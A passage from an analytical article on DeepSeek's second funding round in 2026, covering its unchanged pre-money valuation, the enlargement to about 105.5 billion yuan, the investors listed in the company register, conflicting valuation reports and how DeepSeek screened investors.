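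Even the 42 million yuan is probably too high, because Bloomberg's 480 billion was only a minimum. Reuters' sources were already giving a valuation of about 500 billion in mid-July. This was probably the pre-money valuation, because a post-money valuation of 500 billion with 50 billion of new money would imply a pre-money valuation of 450 billion, well below Bloomberg's minimum. If so, the price did not change and the delay cost investors nothing on this count.

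Investors who had not yet paid also kept their cash for longer, but the gain was trivial. At 1.5% interest, 1 billion yuan earns just under 3 million yuan in ten weeks. Investors who had already paid into a fund may not have received this interest.

The chance to see more of DeepSeek's results before committing was worth more. In July, Yang, Liu and Osawa linked the second round to the company's strong revenue growth in *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans*. Annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, then doubled to $1 billion in about three months, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Because the price stayed at about $74 billion, it fell from roughly 150 times annualized revenue in July to 75 times in October. An investor who signed in July would have received the same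 shares, but would have decided without knowing about that growth.

### What the delay meant for first-round shareholders

First-round shareholders had to wait longer for the second-round price to confirm their paper profits. The second round's new shares diluted Tencent's original 2.85% stake in DeepSeek to about 2.35%, but at the new price that stake was worth 14.2 billion yuan, compared with the 10 billion Tencent had paid.

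Tencent could not have sold its shares in August anyway, because first-round investors had agreed to a five-year lock-up. The Information reported in October that the lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists. A postponed listing would therefore matter much more to these investors than a postponed funding round.

### Why DeepSeek doubled the round at the same price

By 13 October, the target had risen from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion, while the pre-money valuation was still about 500 billion. An investor in one of the participating funds broadly confirmed this to the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报 (*DeepSeek，千亿融资追踪，LP称仍在动态变化*, 2026), but warned that the deal was still changing. DeepSeek declined to comment.

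The published explanations begin with investor demand, which had pushed commitments past 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. An investment banker told 科创板日报 that investors still wanted to put in much of the money left over from the first round, and that DeepSeek wanted to admit more industrial companies. The banker also thought a larger reserve would let DeepSeek fund research for longer and raise money less often. The newspaper does not say that the banker worked on the deal, so this may be an informed guess.

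The Information gave two more reasons, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed in Chinese. DeepSeek wanted to prepare for a possible collapse of the AI bubble, and Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive. During the four-month round, the Chinese price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries.

Chip prices can explain only part of the increase. Servers that cost 50 billion yuan at the old price would cost about 63 billion at the new one, which leaves more than 40 billion of the extra money unexplained.

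The delay could also have hurt investors because server prices were rising, but DeepSeek was short of chips to buy, not of cash. If it had received 50 billion yuan in August and spent it all on servers, it could have bought about 3,300 at the old price, compared with 2,600 at the new price. But it spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, according to 钛媒体, about a fifth of what the first round had raised.

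None of this explains why the price stayed the same. A company with more buyers than shares to sell can usually charge more. At a pre-money valuation of 600 billion yuan, DeepSeek could have raised the final amount by selling a stake of about 15% instead of 17.4%. Perhaps it wanted to leave room for a higher price when it lists, or did not want to reopen terms that investors had already accepted. If investors would have paid more, everyone who bought at the 500 billion yuan valuation benefited from the unchanged price.

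### Who got into the larger round

The Information first published detailed figures for the finished round on 30 October. It reported that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, with state-owned investors contributing about 27%, up from 2% in the first round. Chinese sites repeated these figures within hours. 智东西 and 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) credited The Information, while 钛媒体 credited only "foreign media". Later articles that cite "media reports" for the same figures are therefore not independent evidence.

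The company register provides an independent check on the total raised. Nearly all the new money came through a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which has 31 outside partners. 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) lists their exact shares. Tencent holds 9.5653% and, according to The Information, paid 10 billion yuan, so the whole partnership put in about 104.5 billion. The national AI fund invested another 1 billion outside the partnership, bringing the total to about 105.5 billion.

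The sums in this table follow from the partners' shares.

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Implied sum (billion yuan) | First round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.6% | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, through three funds | 9.6% | 10 | 5 |
| China Mobile (telecoms) | 7.7% | 8 | none |
| CITIC Securities (investment bank) | 7.7% | 8 | none |
| Monolith | 7.2% | 7.5 | 3 |
| China Life (insurance), through an affiliate | 4.8% | 5 | none |
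| Loyal Valley Capital; Shixiang | 3.3% each | 3.5 each | 1.5 each |
| IDG Capital | 3.3% | 3.5 | 3 |
| Boyu Capital; CPE Yuanfeng; Shixi Capital (investment firms) | 3.3% each | 3.5 each | none |
| Meituan (deliveries); China Telecom; vivo (phones); Midea (appliances); Gaorong Capital; Legend Capital | 2.9% each | 3 each | none |
| Luxshare (electronics) | 2.8% | 2.9 | none |
| NetEase | 2.4% | 2.5 | 3 |
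| CICC (investment bank), through two entities | 1.9% | 2 | none |
| A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.6% | 1.7 | none |
| Ctrip (travel); GigaDevice (chips); Hengdian Capital; Hongzhuo Capital | 1.4% each | 1.5 each | none |
| Xiaohongshu (social media); Geely (cars) | 1.0% each | 1 each | none |

The state's share of the round was about 28.7 billion yuan, or 27%, and came from China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, China Life, CICC, the SMIC fund and the national AI fund.

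The register also makes it likely that the national AI fund was part of the change registered on 17 November, rather than joining a week later. According to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), Hangzhou Chengyan took 3.439 million yuan of the 3.471 million yuan increase in registered capital. The remaining shares amount to 0.16% of DeepSeek and would have cost just under 1 billion yuan.

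The first-round investors on the list contributed about 40 billion yuan through the partnership, and newcomers about 64 billion. Someone close to the deal told 科创板日报 that first-round investors had priority for allocations. If DeepSeek had stopped at 50 billion and the returning investors had taken the same amount, less than 10 billion would have been left for everyone else. DeepSeek might have cut the returning investors' allocations too, but it could not have admitted most of the newcomers on similar terms.

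Many smaller investors also took part through funds. Monolith's fund alone had 13 listed companies as backers, including the video site Bilibili, the bubble tea chain Mixue and the mining company Zijin.

Of the investors on the first round's published list, only JD.com, which reportedly put in 3 billion yuan, appears in neither the partnership nor reports of the second round. It may have invested through somebody else's fund, decided that one investment was enough, or failed to get an allocation. No report gives a reason, so its absence is not evidence that the pause drove it away.

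The new investors got no control over DeepSeek for their money. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) explains that the second round used the same kind of non-voting partnership as the first. Liang still owns about 67.4% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, according to IT Home.

### The valuation that does not add up

Several outlets, including Yicai in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), give DeepSeek's post-money valuation as 615.5 billion yuan. But a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan plus 105.5 billion of new money adds up to 605.5 billion.

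The register supports the lower figure. The new shares make up 17.43% of the company, so if they sold for 105.5 billion yuan, the whole company is worth about 605 billion. At a valuation of 615.5 billion, the same money would have bought 17.14%.

The higher figure was already circulating on 30 October, when 金融界 included it in a summary of The Information's report. 智东西 summarized the same report in more detail but did not mention the higher figure. None of these articles explains the extra 10 billion. It may be a one-digit error, since Chinese reports use units of 100 million yuan, in which the two figures are 6,055 and 6,155. Or the higher figure may count shares that DeepSeek has reserved for employees but not yet issued.

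*AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣*, an article in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, gives a third valuation of 607.8 billion yuan, also without an explanation. The differences hardly matter to investors, who paid for a set number of shares regardless of the reported valuation. But subtracting 105.5 billion from 615.5 billion gives a pre-money valuation of 510 billion, which would suggest that DeepSeek raised the price during the round, although there is no other evidence that it did.

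### How DeepSeek screened the money behind the funds

An allocation through a fund did not guarantee a place in the round, because DeepSeek wanted to know whose money the fund was investing. One person who tried and failed to invest through a special-purpose vehicle told 科创板日报 that the source of the money and the people behind it were checked, but that nobody explained the criteria or the reason for the refusal. The person said they had almost never come across this in other private investments.

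In a similar case in November, several fund managers had been competing to bring in the same investor, but it failed DeepSeek's review after a manager submitted its name, according to 科创板日报. Other investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and were generally told the terms were not negotiable. One state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining the partnership structure. Some people decided to wait after calculating how taxes and fees would affect their returns.

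DeepSeek was already screening investors in the first round, more than a month before the leaked transcript spread online, so the screening did not start in response to the leak. In June, 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that Liang's team had demanded to check the identity of every investor behind the participating funds, to prevent shares from ending up with unknown owners. According to the same report, Liang used the five-year lock-up to keep out investors who wanted a quick exit.

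The screening also seems badly designed for catching whoever leaked the recording. It applied to people trying to invest through funds, many of whom had probably never heard Liang speak. First-round investors were much more likely to have been at the May meeting, but DeepSeek gave them priority.

Preparation for a listing is a better explanation. A company that applies to list in mainland China has to disclose its shareholders and may have to identify the people behind them, which is much easier to do before they own the shares. The larger number of funds in the second round would have made this more important. The leak may have made Liang stricter, which would fit his decision to vet the final investors himself, but nothing in the reports shows that DeepSeek rejected anyone because of it.

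科创板日报 reported that investors in the second round received relatively few documents about DeepSeek. The leak may have contributed to this, but it is not clearly the cause, because an investor had turned down DeepSeek's shares over a similar lack of information before the transcript came out.

### Demand while AI shares were falling

Investors put 105.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek while shares in its listed rivals were weak. MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen sharply by late October, partly because pre-listing investors became free to sell during the summer. An investor comparing DeepSeek with those companies might have expected a discount, so keeping July's price was less generous to investors than it would have been in a rising market.

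Investors completed the DeepSeek round at least eight days before 30 October, the worst day for technology shares in these reports, so that day's falls did not affect demand for it. Intel was down 30% in New York trading that day and an index of American chip companies was down 6%, according to 钛媒体's news feed. It is unknown whether investors would have paid the same price in November.

There is little reason to think the pause caused the demand for the second round. The first round had already attracted about twice as much money as DeepSeek accepted, and by October the company had released a successful new model and its annualized revenue had doubled. The pause may have made the shares seem scarcer, but no investor has said so.

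The longer delay probably helped turn that demand into money, because some of the funds were not ready in July. Shixi Capital set up its fund for DeepSeek on 31 August and enlarged it by 1.135 billion yuan, to 3.92 billion, on 18 September. Two of the three CATL funds announced their main commitments on 15 September. Monolith's fund was still taking in new investors in October, when filings listed its size as 6.02 billion yuan, and it eventually put 7.5 billion into DeepSeek. These investors might have found the money sooner with an earlier deadline. But Monolith's fund was still about 1.5 billion yuan short of its final investment more than a month after the late-August signing date DeepSeek set after the pause.
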